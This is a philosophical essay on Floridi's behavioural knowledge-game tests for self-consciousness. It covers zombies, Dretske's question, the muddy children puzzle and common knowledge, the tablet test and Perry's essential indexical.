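# Behavioural tests for consciousness and whether a group of non-conscious agents could pass them by coordinating its answers

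## Zombies, self-consciousness and tests that go by behaviour

A behavioural test for consciousness sets its subjects a task and counts success as a sign that they are conscious. The tester judges only their performance, without examining their inner workings or relying on their reports of what they feel. In 2005 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed such a test in *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game*. It belongs to a family of puzzles he called the knowledge game, in which players must work out a state that somebody has put them in. He designed the hardest version so that only a self-aware being should win.

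Behavioural tests for consciousness face a problem when non-conscious agents can pool information. Suppose a guard puts a conscious prisoner in one of two conditions that the prisoner cannot tell apart by feel. When the guard asks which it is, the prisoner says he does not know, then works out the answer from the fact that he has just said so, and corrects himself. The guard then asks three zombies, beings who see, hear, talk and reason as well as the prisoner but have no experience. They also say they do not know, then pool what they have heard from one another and correct themselves. On the guard's record, the three zombies together did as well as the prisoner, in the same two steps.

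Floridi anticipated this. He granted that the three would pass and argued that a fair test has to let them, but denied that passing makes them conscious. Whether those claims are compatible depends a good deal on what "conscious" means in each.

### Two senses of "conscious"

In everyday speech, a person is conscious when awake rather than asleep or under anaesthetic, and an animal is conscious when it takes in its surroundings and responds to them. Floridi sets both senses aside. A being could be awake and deal well with the world, and the puzzling question about it would still be open.

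The first relevant sense of consciousness is phenomenal consciousness, which is having experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be in its states, in the phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. For example, coffee smells a certain way to you, and a stubbed toe hurts.

The second is self-consciousness, which is awareness of oneself as oneself and of one's own mental states. Floridi includes in it knowing that one thinks and knowing what one is thinking. The definition says "as oneself" because you can know something about a person without realising that the person is you. Suppose you see on a shop's security screen that a customer has an open rucksack, and only afterwards realise that you are the customer. At first you knew that the customer's rucksack was open, but you didn't know that it was yours, and you would reach for the zip only once you knew that.

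Floridi thinks that anything self-conscious is also phenomenally conscious, so a test for self-consciousness also serves as a test for phenomenal consciousness. The link between the two needs a separate argument, because a test could reliably detect self-consciousness even if self-consciousness can occur without phenomenal consciousness.

### Turing's model

The best-known behavioural test is one for thinking. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He proposed this test to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to deserve discussion.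 Typing hides looks and voice, so the machine does not have to imitate them. Turing guessed that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

Turing considered an objection about consciousness when he proposed his test. He quoted a 1949 lecture in which a Professor Jefferson refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions that it felt, and could "not only write it but know that it had written it". Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would leave each of us sure of no mind but our own. In practice, people follow what he called the polite convention that everyone thinks, and they use oral examinations to find out whether a student has understood a subject or merely learnt it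 by rote. He imagined a machine that could explain under questioning why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy contrivance. Turing accepted that consciousness remained mysterious, but he thought nobody had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

Jefferson had demanded both that the machine feel something and that it know it had written the sonnet, without separating the two demands. The second is close to what Floridi's test checks, since his player has to realise that the words it has just heard are its own. Turing wrote that a machine can be its own subject matter, for instance when it helps to make up its own programs or predicts the effect of a change in its own structure. But a machine could do all of that and still be in your position before you recognised yourself on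 the shop's screen, with plenty of information about something but no idea that the thing is itself.

### Two kinds of zombie

In philosophy, the standard zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* also makes it a physical duplicate of a human being. Your zombie twin smells roasting coffee and exclaims that it loves the smell, just as you would, so it seems to be talking about an experience it does not have. Some zombies even spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Hardly anybody believes that zombies exist. Philosophers mostly argue over whether they are possible, because if they are, the physical facts about us apparently do not settle whether we have experience.

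A zombie, as standardly defined, gives every answer you would give, in Turing's game or any other, so no behavioural test can detect it. Functionalists deny that zombies are possible. They hold that a mental state consists in its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other inner states, so a being with all the same relations would also have the experience. Behavioural tests could still fail if functionalists are right, because on most versions of the view mental states depend partly on inner organisation, and two beings might behave alike but be organised differently inside.

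Floridi describes a different kind of zombie, which has a person's perception, language and reasoning, but neither phenomenal consciousness nor self-consciousness. He concludes that a zombie called Z can know that Z is in a certain state, but not that it is Z or that the state is its own. It is always in the position you were in at the shop's screen before you recognised yourself. When it speaks, it hears a voice and understands the sentence, but cannot identify itself as the speaker. Floridi finds an earlier version of this zombie in Spinoza, who wrote that some sceptics are so blind to their own minds that they affirm and doubt without knowing that they do, and that they should be regarded as automata.

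Floridi's zombie differs from the standard zombie, which does everything you do, in one exception. The exception shows in behaviour if someone sets up the right situation, so a behavioural test can detect it.

Floridi does not draw attention to the change. He presents his zombie as a refinement of the usual one, and he also says that its dealings with the world need only be indistinguishable, by us, from an ordinary person's. Both descriptions can be true only if the inability stays hidden in daily life and shows up under the special conditions of the game. This is a lot to ask, because a being that never knew which voice in the room was its own would behave oddly in ordinary company. One can still stipulate such a being, as long as nobody applies results about it to the standard zombie, which by definition passes Floridi's test exactly as an ordinary person does.

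### Dretske's question

Tests of this kind address how we know that we are conscious, a problem Floridi took from a fellow philosopher, Fred Dretske. Dretske's 2003 essay, *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, takes it for granted that you know this and asks how. Dretske uses "zombie" to mean a human-like creature that is not conscious of anything. He says he does not care whether such creatures are possible, because he uses them as a vivid way to ask his question.

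Dretske's difficulty is that nothing you are aware of is evidence that you are aware of it. When you open the fridge and see beer, what you see carries information about the beer but not about your seeing it, because the beer would be the same if you were a zombie in front of the same fridge. Shutting your eyes and opening them again doesn't help. If you do this in front of a newspaper, you know that something changes, but the newspaper stays the same, so you can't learn of the change from the newspaper. Dretske contrasts the difference between smooth glass and rough sandpaper, which you feel with your fingers, with the difference between feeling glass and not feeling it, which you know about but do not feel.

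Dretske argues that you cannot tell that you are conscious even from being in pain. The obvious objection is that a pain nobody feels is not a pain, whereas a beer can sit in a fridge with nobody aware of it, so anyone in pain is conscious and can tell as much from the pain. Dretske admits that he once found this convincing. He answers it by inventing the word "crock" for a rock that you see. Crocks exist only while you see them, and a world in which you were a zombie would contain none. Yet you cannot prove that you are conscious by pointing at a crock, because it looks exactly like a rock, and to know that it is a crock you must already know that you see it. He thinks the same is true of pain. If you take away your awareness of the pain, something remains, perhaps the condition of the injured tooth, which he calls protopain. A zombie may have protopain too. Protopain has all the features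 that you notice when your tooth hurts, except that nobody is aware of it, so you cannot tell from those features whether you have pain or only protopain.

One can say that we know it by introspection. Dretske agrees, but objects that this only names the unknown method. You can tell that there is beer in the fridge by how the beer looks. But when you find out that you are seeing beer, you do not come across a second object, the seeing, with its own look to identify it by.

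When Dretske read a draft at a conference in Bielefeld, the audience suggested a neater solution. If zombies have no beliefs, nobody can falsely believe that they are not a zombie, and a belief that is never wrong seems a good candidate for knowledge. Dretske had sympathy for this, since he too held that knowledge depends on reliable connections between beliefs and facts, but he thought it was too easy. Many people imagine zombies that have beliefs and lack only experience. Besides, a belief that cannot be false can still fall short of knowledge. If the human body needs some particular physical condition to stay alive, everyone who believes that the condition holds is right, but nobody has learnt any physiology that way. Knowledge also requires grounds, and Dretske could not find any. He finally wondered whether we are certain because we confuse the things we are aware of with our awareness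 of them.

### The cook and the gourmet test

Floridi concedes most of this, including that no feature of experience marks it as experience. But he thinks "How do you know?" can be either of two questions. The first is how you *do* know, meaning which experience or fact informed you. The second is how you *could* know, meaning whether there is any way, perhaps one you have never used, for someone like you to establish the thing and explain how. Dretske may well be right that the first has no answer. Floridi objects that Dretske gives up on the second as well, and points out that Dretske himself sometimes asks only for *a* way of knowing.

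He explains the shift with the example of a cook. You know you are a good cook, and someone asks how you know. Good cooking comes with no special sensation that would satisfy both of you, so you agree on a gourmet test, you cook, and the judges pass you. Nobody doubted your ability beforehand, but now you have something to cite when someone asks how you know.

Floridi himself raises the natural objection that passing a test does not explain how you knew the result beforehand. Hardly any good cook is good because of an exam, and a certificate does not explain what good cooking takes. He replies first that both sides had already agreed the original question might have no answer, so the test cannot be faulted for not answering it. He also argues that a good test does more than sort people correctly. The judges examine your cooking while you cook, so in passing you go through the process that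 makes someone a good cook, and you know that you have gone through it. He calls this kind of test informative, unlike a criterion that just happens to work, such as picking out Mary's friend at a party as the person nearest the window, which may be correct for the moment but gives you almost no information about him.

The analogy with cooks is weaker than it looks in one respect, because anyone who distrusts the gourmet test can eat the winners' food and reject the test if it lets bad cooks through. Nobody has a separate list of who is conscious against which to check a test for consciousness, so we have to rely entirely on the argument that only a self-conscious player could produce the winning answer.

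Floridi claims only that passing his test is sufficient for being conscious, not that it is necessary. A being that fails the test, or cannot take it, may still be conscious, just as a person may drive well and fail the driving test. Otherwise the test would rule out infants and apes, who cannot play a game of spoken questions and inferences. In a later reply to the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord in *The Philosophy of Information*, Floridi (2010) explains that a test has the form of a conditional, such as "if John can run the marathon, then John is fit". He adds that his own test is meant to let you show how you know that you are conscious, given that you are.

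The claim that any being that passes the test is conscious allows for conscious beings that fail, but a single unconscious being that passed would refute it. The three zombies in the next cell matter for this reason. They might pass as a group if each can handle one part of the test, even if none could pass alone. In the same reply, Floridi calls the success of his zombie group "slightly puzzling". It raises three questions: whether a single player without consciousness can pass the test, whether a group of such players can pass it together, and, if a group can, whether the group is conscious or passing is weaker evidence of consciousness than Floridi supposed.

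## How players work out their own state from what they see and hear

In every version of the knowledge game, the players know which states the experimenter may have put them in. Floridi lets them perceive, talk and reason, but he rules out introspection, internal self-tests and any other direct access to their own condition, so a player can only infer its state. He excludes introspection because a test that relied on it would have to explain it, and it is about as hard to explain as consciousness. Depending on the version, the player gets its information from the other players, the state itself, the question or, in the tablet test, its own answer.

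### Three red fezzes

In the first version, a guard shows three prisoners, A, B and C, three red fezzes and two blue ones. He blindfolds them, puts a red fez on each, hides the blue ones and takes the blindfolds off. Each prisoner can now see the other two prisoners' fezzes but not his own. The guard promises to free a prisoner who correctly names the colour of his own fez and to execute one who gets it wrong or cheats. He asks A first, and A says he doesn't know. B, who heard A, says he doesn't know either. C, who heard both, immediately says that his fez is red.

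Two colours on three heads give eight possible assignments. The table shows when C can rule out each one from what he hears alone.

| | A | B | C | When C can strike it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | red | never |
| 2 | red | red | blue | after B's answer |
| 3 | red | blue | red | never |
| 4 | red | blue | blue | after A's answer |
| 5 | blue | red | red | never |
| 6 | blue | red | blue | after B's answer |
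| 7 | blue | blue | red | never |
| 8 | blue | blue | blue | at the start |

We can rule out row 8 because the guard has only two blue fezzes. If A had seen two blue fezzes, he would have known that his own was red. He didn't know, so B and C are not both wearing blue, which rules out row 4. B has worked this out too, so if he had seen a blue fez on C, he would have known that his own was red, whatever A was wearing. But B didn't know, so C is not wearing blue, which rules out rows 2 and 6. C's fez is red in all four remaining rows.

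C doesn't need to see anyone. He could be blind, or the prisoners could queue facing a wall, with A at the back seeing B and C, B seeing only C, and C seeing only the wall. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a 1956 puzzle from a Dutch magazine, in which four rowers sit one behind another, wearing caps from a stock of three red and four blue. One day the rower at the back, who can see the other three caps, announces at once that he knows his colour. Those three can't include all four blue caps, so he can be sure of his colour only if he sees all three red ones, which means his own is blue.

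C has no special access to his own fez either. A passer-by who knew how many fezzes of each colour the guard had and heard the first two answers through the door could work out C's colour just as well as C could.

Asking the prisoners one after another (sequential play) favours C. A has no earlier answers to go on. B knows that his own "I don't know" will give C the solution, and that he would have it himself if he were in C's place. Floridi thinks B could use this to prove that other minds exist, since B has the same table as C but cannot use it because he isn't C, though the order of questioning seems too weak a basis for that conclusion.

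In simultaneous play the guard questions all three prisoners at once, in rounds. Floridi calls this the fair version, meaning only that no prisoner has more information than another. In the first round they all say no. This removes every row with two blue fezzes, because the man in red would have seen them both and known his colour. That leaves four rows: the all-red one and three with a single blue fez. In the second round they all say no again. If there had been one blue fez, each man in red would have seen it and reasoned that if his own were blue too, the other man in red would have known his colour in the first round. Both would therefore have known their colour by the second round. Since neither did, only the all-red row is left, and the three say "red" together before the guard can ask a third time.

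In simultaneous play, the number of possibilities falls from eight to seven to four to one, so an outsider learns all three players' colours. Sequential play stops with four possibilities left, so an outsider who hears C's answer learns only C's colour.

### Muddy children and common knowledge

The fez game is a small case of the muddy children puzzle, a standard example in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. In a group of children, *k* have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them all that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if they are muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time. They all say no for the first *k* − 1 rounds, and in round *k* all the muddy children say yes.

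Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) prove this by induction on *k* in *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*. If only one child is muddy, it sees no mud on anyone else, so it knows it is muddy and says yes in round 1. Suppose the result holds for *k* − 1 muddy children, and let there be *k*. Each muddy child sees *k* − 1 muddy foreheads. It reasons that if it were clean, those children would be the only muddy ones and would say yes in round *k* − 1. When they don't, it concludes that it is muddy and says yes in round *k*. A clean child sees *k* muddy foreheads, so it has to wait one round longer, and it learns that it is clean when the others say yes.

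*Grounded Continuation (2026)*, which describes a program for checking conversations with language models, works through a case with two muddy children and one clean one, where the possibilities also fall from eight to seven to four to one. In the prisoners' puzzle, red corresponds to mud. All three prisoners wear red, so *k* is three and they answer in round three. The guard shows them that he has only two blue fezzes, which lets them know that at least one of them is in red, just as the father lets the children know that at least one of them is muddy.

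The prisoners need to see the guard's stock, even though each can see two red fezzes and so already knows that at least one fez is red. Suppose the guard had not shown it to them. Whatever A saw, he could not work out the colour of his own fez, so he would say no. B and C would say no for the same reason, and this would happen in all eight rows. Because the answers would be the same in every row, they would rule nothing out, and every later round would start exactly where the first did. Fagin and colleagues prove the same for any number of muddy children, none of whom ever finds out whether they are muddy unless the father makes his announcement.

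So the announcement must add something, even though everyone already knows the fact it states. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines levels of knowledge that show what it adds. Let *p* be the fact that at least one fez is red, and write E*p* for "everyone knows *p*". Then E²*p* means that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*, E³*p* adds another "everyone knows that", and so on. The group has common knowledge of *p* if Eᵐ*p* holds for every number *m*.

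With *k* muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹*p* holds before the father speaks and Eᵏ*p* does not, and Eᵏ*p* is what the children need. One can check this for the prisoners, where *k* is three:

- A knows *p*, because he sees two red fezzes.
- A knows that B knows *p*, because he can see that B is looking at C's red fez.
- For all A knows, his own fez is blue. In that case B would see one blue fez and one red, and would have to allow that his own was blue too. If it were, C would be looking at two blue fezzes and would not know that any fez was red. So A cannot be sure that B is sure that C knows *p*.

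A needs this third level in the second round because he has to work out what B would infer from C's silence. B can infer something from it only if B is sure that C knew *p* from the start. A can rely on B being sure of this once the guard has shown all of them the five fezzes together.

If the father told each child privately that somebody was muddy, and two or more children were muddy, no child could work out whether it was muddy itself. Fagin and colleagues add that the children would lack common knowledge even if each had secretly hidden a microphone on all the others. Each would then know that the others had been told, but not that the others knew this about everyone else. What they knew would be enough to solve the puzzle with two muddy children, but not with three.

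van Ditmarsch has a version with letters. The father promises each of three children, Anne, Bill and Cath, an envelope with information about the mud. All the envelopes arrive before his first question, but no child knows whether the others have theirs yet. If only Anne is muddy, she steps forward at once. If Anne and Bill are both muddy, neither ever does. When Bill stays put the first time, Anne can't tell whether he is looking at mud on her forehead or still waiting for his post.

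The children must also be able to count on one another's eyesight, hearing, logic and honesty, and again it isn't enough for each to do so privately. One child's lapse can mislead the others. In another of van Ditmarsch's cases, only Anne is muddy, but she wrongly fails to step forward, so Bill and Cath, who are both clean, step forward in the second round, each convinced of being muddy.

Common knowledge has infinitely many levels, but Fagin and colleagues point out that nobody acquires them one at a time. A public announcement puts all the hearers in a situation where the announced fact is true and where they all know that they are in that situation, and every level follows at once.

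### Distributed knowledge

At the other end of the scale is distributed knowledge, which a group has when a fact follows from what its members know between them, even if no member knows it. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but they could work it out by talking to each other.

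The prisoners begin the game with distributed knowledge of all three colours, because A sees the fezzes of B and C, and B sees A's. They could all go free immediately by telling each other what they see, which is presumably what the guard means by cheating. They are allowed to say aloud that they don't know their own colour. Each admission reveals that what the speaker sees isn't enough to settle his own colour, and after two rounds each prisoner knows all three colours. Halpern and Moses call this change from distributed to individual knowledge fact discovery. In their computing example, a system may have distributed knowledge that its parts are deadlocked, each waiting for another, before any single part has detected it.

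Distributed and common knowledge can also coincide. If several processors know only what is in a single memory they all share, then whatever one of them knows, all of them know, and they all know that they do. The fez game is a puzzle only because each player has its own view. If the players shared a single memory, the game would be trivial, because each could look up what the others saw on its head.

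### Programs in place of the prisoners

The prisoners need only logic and the information in the room, which is the number of fezzes, the colours each can see and the answers each can hear. Floridi concludes that machines or zombies could replace them. He imagines three networked computers that have to find out whether they are switched on, with three green lights for "on" and two red ones for "off" in place of the fezzes. They can solve this just as the prisoners did. If they are put in a black box, the box gives the right answer when asked about its state, and seems to someone outside to be aware that it is on. Inside, three programs each observe the other two and eliminate cases, and none of them inspects itself.

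Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, built software that automatically writes programs of this kind. They started from the instruction "if you know whether you are muddy, say yes, and otherwise do nothing". Their software replaced the condition about knowing with an equivalent test on values that the child can observe, which are the other foreheads and the answers so far, so the finished programs contain no reference to knowledge. When *k* children are muddy, the first yes comes in round *k*, as the theorem requires. The faster of their two versions handled a case with ten children, which has 1,023 possible starting positions, in 57 seconds.

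So a correct answer in this version is no evidence of consciousness. It doesn't require self-consciousness either, because C works out that the fez on C is red, and he can do that without realising that he is C. He does have to take the guard's "your fez" to mean the fez on C, but a name tag would be enough for that. Floridi's zombie could therefore answer correctly, and a robot, a zombie and a human could play as a team and all go free.

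### Boots that hurt

Perhaps the fez is too easy because a player's own fez makes no difference to him. In the second version, the guard has five pairs of boots that look alike. Three pairs crush the wearer's feet and two are ordinary. He puts the crushing boots on all three prisoners and questions them together, and they all answer correctly straight away.

Floridi calls such states bootstrapping states, by analogy with the short sequence of instructions that prepares a computer to receive a longer one. The boots press on the player's foot, and he can tell from the pressure alone which kind they are. He needs more information than in the fez game, because some has to come from his own state, but far fewer steps.

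This version involves pain, but it doesn't catch the zombies because the player only has to register the pressure and draw the conclusion. A zombie can register it through Dretske's protopain, which is whatever it has in place of pain, and a robot can use a pressure sensor in each foot. The human's pain may well involve something that the other two lack, but all three give the guard the same answer.

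The guard could instead choose a state that humans and zombies can detect but robots cannot. Floridi rejects this because the robot would then lose for lack of a sensor, which is no more interesting than its lack of a heartbeat. Marking the boots with a barcode that only the robot can read would put the humans and zombies at the same disadvantage. Players who can detect the state all win, and those who cannot have not really played, so the boots do not distinguish humans, zombies and robots. Floridi grants Dretske that appealing to what the boots feel like will not show how you know you are not a zombie.

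### A question that answers itself

The third version uses five glasses, three of water and two of a drink that causes complete deafness. The prisoners drink, and the guard asks A which kind he had. A answers at once that it was water, because he has just heard the question.

Floridi calls this a self-answering question. A learns what was in his glass from the fact that he heard the question, and he would have learnt nothing if the guard had put it in writing. The wording doesn't reveal the answer, as it does in "How many were the four evangelists?". Nor does asking the question make the answer true, in the way that opening the fridge to see whether the light is on switches it on.

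Floridi sets out the whole process in ten steps. Applied to the drink, they run as follows:

1. Each prisoner can end up in one of two states, having drunk water or having drunk the deafening drink.
2. A learns this.
3. A drinks, and is now in one of the two states.
4. A learns this too.
5. In fact, A drank water.
6. Nobody tells A so.
7. The guard asks A which drink he had.
8. A hears the question.
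9. A reasons: "If A had taken the deafening drink, A would be deaf. If A were deaf, A could not have heard the question. But A heard it. So A is not deaf, so A did not take the deafening drink, and the only other drink was water."
10. A answers that he drank water.

The player works out his own state entirely in step 9, where he reasons backwards from a question he has understood to what must be true of him if he could receive it. In the fez game, by contrast, he reasons forwards from what he sees and hears to its consequences. Floridi calls the ability to reason backwards in this way reflection, and stresses that he means a skill in handling meanings, not inner awareness.

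Floridi finds the same pattern in the dispute over Descartes's argument that he must exist because he was thinking. Hobbes and Gassendi objected that "I walk, therefore I am" would work just as well. Floridi sides with Descartes, because nobody can consider the question "Are you thinking?" without thinking, so the answer must be yes. Considering "Are you walking?" doesn't settle the answer in the same way, since you could be dreaming that you walk.

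Since his zombies understand language as well as we do, Floridi infers that they can make the backward step whenever a question allows it, and so win the game. He thought the machines of 2005 could not. A computer responds to an ordinary query by searching the possible answers, but a self-answering question requires the player to stop searching and consider the fact that someone has asked it. A programmer could write in the rule that anyone who hears the guard is not deaf, but this would win only that game, and not another of the same type with a different drink and question. Machines would need human-level common sense to win such games in general, and in 2005 nobody knew how to build that. Ready-made answers are still a concern, and *Beyond Memorization (2026)* uses the muddy children puzzle to test whether language models reason about knowledge or reproduce familiar patterns.

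Floridi also says that playing as a group wouldn't help the machines, because the other machines' answers would give a machine nothing further to go on. But if B answers the guard, B has evidently heard him, so B's answer is informative about B's drink. To use that information, a machine would have to infer what made the answer possible, which is the step that Floridi says it cannot take. His conclusion therefore still holds for machines that cannot take that step alone, even if his reason for it doesn't.

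He gave these claims what he called a "best before" date, limiting them to current and foreseeable machines. He did not rule out that machines might one day answer such questions, and he accepted that their makers would then have created zombies. About ten years later, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, programmed robots to pass the tablet test, which is supposed to be harder.

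It is less clear why the zombie should do so well. The argument in step 9 needs the premise that A heard the question. A zombie hears and understands the question, but on Floridi's account it doesn't know that it is A, so it needs some other way to tell that A was the one who heard it. Perhaps it labels whatever reaches its ears "heard by A", as a program can label its inputs, without knowing that it is A. That would be enough to pass the drink test, but then it could presumably also label whatever leaves its mouth "said by A". Floridi needs the zombie to be unable to do that in the tablet test, where a player has to learn from its own voice that it can still speak.

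## The tablet test and what a single player needs to pass it

Floridi expects zombies to lose the fourth version of the knowledge game. In this version, the guard offers the three prisoners five tablets, three innocuous and two that make the taker mute. Each prisoner takes one without knowing which kind it is, and all three get innocuous ones. The guard then asks A which kind he took.

None of the earlier methods helps A. He can't work out which tablet he took by looking at B and C, and they haven't spoken yet. He can't feel any difference between the two kinds of tablet. Hearing the question doesn't help either, because a mute person could hear it too. So A truthfully answers that he doesn't know. The test isn't about being able to talk in the first person, but some people who discussed the paper with Floridi wondered whether it was, so he has A say "Heaven knows" rather than "I do not know".

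A has now heard himself speak, and he can reason as follows:

1. If I had taken a muting tablet, I could not have said "Heaven knows".
2. I did say it, because I heard myself and saw the guard react.
3. So I did not take a muting tablet.
4. The only other tablets were innocuous, so I took one of those.

A corrects his answer and wins. He reasons backward, as in the drink test, but starts from his own answer instead of the guard's question. The rules forbid private self-tests, such as trying out a word under one's breath. A's first answer also works as a self-test, but it is allowed because he gives it publicly as an answer, not to find anything out.

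A doesn't need to know anything about B and C, or how many tablets of each kind there are. He could reason in the same way if he had drawn the only innocuous tablet out of a hundred. Floridi judges the test by A alone because players who answer later can also use the voices they have heard. The test doesn't have to involve speech. The guard could hand out tablets that paralyse the arms and have the prisoners answer by raising an arm. Any means of communication works, as long as using it proves that the player can use it.

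### Who said "Heaven knows"?

To get from his first answer to his second, A has to link three descriptions to one person: the agent who made a report, the agent who is ignorant according to that report, and the agent who may or may not be mute. Floridi holds that A must first recognise that these are the same agent, and then that this agent is himself, the player whom the guard asked.

A player who heard "Heaven knows" could conclude that whoever said it can speak and so took an innocuous tablet, without realising that the tablet was his own. Floridi thinks a zombie gets stuck here. He writes that a zombie can walk and jump but cannot infer from this that it exists, because it does not know that it is the one walking and jumping. Likewise, it says "Heaven knows", hears a voice say it, and does nothing further. He concludes that a player who corrects himself is self-conscious and so not a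 zombie.

He adds that the agents who fail lack self-consciousness, but this claim is not justified, since he allows that a conscious being may fail. A self-conscious prisoner who is tired, says "Heaven knows" and gives it no more thought will also fail.

Knowing that A spoke is different from knowing that I spoke, and Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, shows why the difference matters with a story about himself. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, pushing his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

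Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Without that further belief, it would explain no more than a belief that de Gaulle was making a mess.

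Descriptions work no better than names. Perry imagines thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still have to believe that *he* was that philosopher before he looked in his own cart. The description could also be wrong. He might have forgotten that he had shaved that day and gone to a different supermarket, but he would still be right that he was making a mess. Seeing himself is not enough either. If there were mirrors at the ends of the counter, he might mistake his own reflection for the other shopper and say truly, "He is making a mess," but then push his cart faster instead of looking in it.

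Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who says them, when and where. Perry calls the "I" in "I am making a mess" essential because the explanation of what he did fails when another term replaces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* illustrates the same point with Sophocles' Oedipus, who first thinks that the son of Laius and Jocasta was prophesied to kill Laius, and only later that he himself was.

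Perry also imagines giving lost hikers a true-false exam. Two hikers who trust the same guidebook may mark every sentence in it the same way and still disagree about where they are. Their disagreement appears only if the exam includes a sentence such as "This is Gilmore Lake". One could give a similar exam in the guard's cell. A human A and a zombie A would both mark as true that the guard asked A, that somebody said "Heaven knows", and that whoever said it is not mute. On Floridi's account, they would give different answers to "It was I who said it".

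So far Perry's work supports Floridi, but Perry's account of the missing item supports him less. Perry does not think he learnt a special fact in the supermarket that only he could grasp, since anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess. But only John Perry can believe it by being in the state that people express with "I am making a mess". Perry identifies that state by its effects on behaviour. Good-hearted shoppers who are in it look in their own carts. Another criterion he mentions, at least for articulate and sincere adults, is being disposed to say the sentence.

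None of this involves experience. In Perry's terms, Floridi's zombie lacks a state that would lead it from hearing a voice to correcting its own answer. Perry doesn't address the separate question of whether a being needs experience to have such a state.

Some philosophers doubt that indexicals matter to action. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent does not in general have to take account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. If so, a zombie might need only a plain name for itself, provided the name was connected in the right way to its actions. Perry replies in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that essential indexicals do exist in the sense he intended.

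### From self-consciousness to experience

Even if A's correction proves him self-conscious, Floridi needs a further step, because Dretske's question was mainly about experience. He argues that a being without any phenomenal consciousness does not have any self-consciousness. The winner of the tablet test has some self-consciousness, so he also has some phenomenal consciousness. The argument is valid, so if we grant that the winner is self-conscious, only the first premise is open to dispute.

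Floridi defends the premise by saying that you cannot be someone, be aware that you are that person, and yet not know what it is like to be that person. Knowing this, he says, is just knowing what it is like to be yourself. This is true of anyone who has experiences. But the dispute is about a being that thinks of itself as "I" and has no experiences. There is nothing it is like to be such a being, so it has nothing of that sort to know. The argument would rule out such a being only if we already assumed that a being with thoughts about itself must have experiences.

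He also says that the player comes to realise what it is like to be in the state he has identified, that of not being mute. This fits the tablet test badly. The guard chose tablets that the player could not tell apart by feel, because otherwise the player could answer by feel, as in the boots game. A human player probably does experience something when he hears his own voice, but the four steps of the player's reasoning use only the fact that he spoke, not what speaking was like.

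Floridi draws support from Uriah Kriegel, whom he credits with establishing half of a two-way link between the two sorts of consciousness. Kriegel (2004), in *Consciousness and self-consciousness*, distinguishes being self-conscious *of* a thought (transitive self-consciousness) from thinking it self-consciously (intransitive self-consciousness), and argues that consciousness depends on the intransitive kind. This makes self-consciousness necessary for consciousness. Floridi acknowledges that he needs it to be sufficient, but thinks Kriegel's half makes the other half much easier to argue for. It isn't clear why, since the fact that fire needs oxygen, for example, doesn't suggest that there is fire wherever there is oxygen.

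The kind of self-consciousness is a problem as well as the direction of the implication. A player who works out that he was the one who spoke has reached a conclusion about himself, which looks like the transitive kind. Floridi also cites a 2003 article in which Kriegel says that a mental state is conscious "when, and only when, it involves implicit self-awareness". This implication runs in both directions, but it concerns an awareness already implicit in having the state, whereas the tablet test elicits an explicit inference. To connect them, Floridi would have to show that nobody can draw such an inference about themselves without the implicit awareness.

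Phenomenologists hold a view close to Kriegel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, they think that every experience is implicitly marked as mine and so includes a minimal self-consciousness. They think people have this minimal form before they can recognise themselves in a mirror or use "I" properly. So they too infer self-consciousness from experience, but not the sort that a player shows by correcting himself.

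Floridi's definition also combines awareness of oneself with awareness of one's mental states, although it is possible to have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness of Self* illustrates this with David Armstrong's theory from 1968. For Armstrong, a mental state is conscious because its owner perceives it, but perceiving it doesn't involve attributing it to anyone. If that is possible, one could be aware of a pain without thinking of it as one's own. The tablet test requires something close to the reverse, since A has to attribute an utterance to himself but doesn't have to notice any experience.

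For readers who remain unconvinced, Floridi adds that Dretske, at least, seems happy to concede that the two sorts of consciousness are connected, and that Dretske was right when he used to find the argument from self-consciousness convincing. Dretske's essay doesn't support this. The argument that had once convinced him was the one from pain, and he grants only that we are necessarily conscious of our own pains and tickles. This means that no sensation goes unfelt, but it doesn't imply that whoever can think "I spoke" has sensations. Near the end, Dretske writes that infants and animals are conscious and do not know that they are, which is hard to reconcile with Floridi's remark that the two sorts of consciousness are sides of one coin, to be taken or left together.

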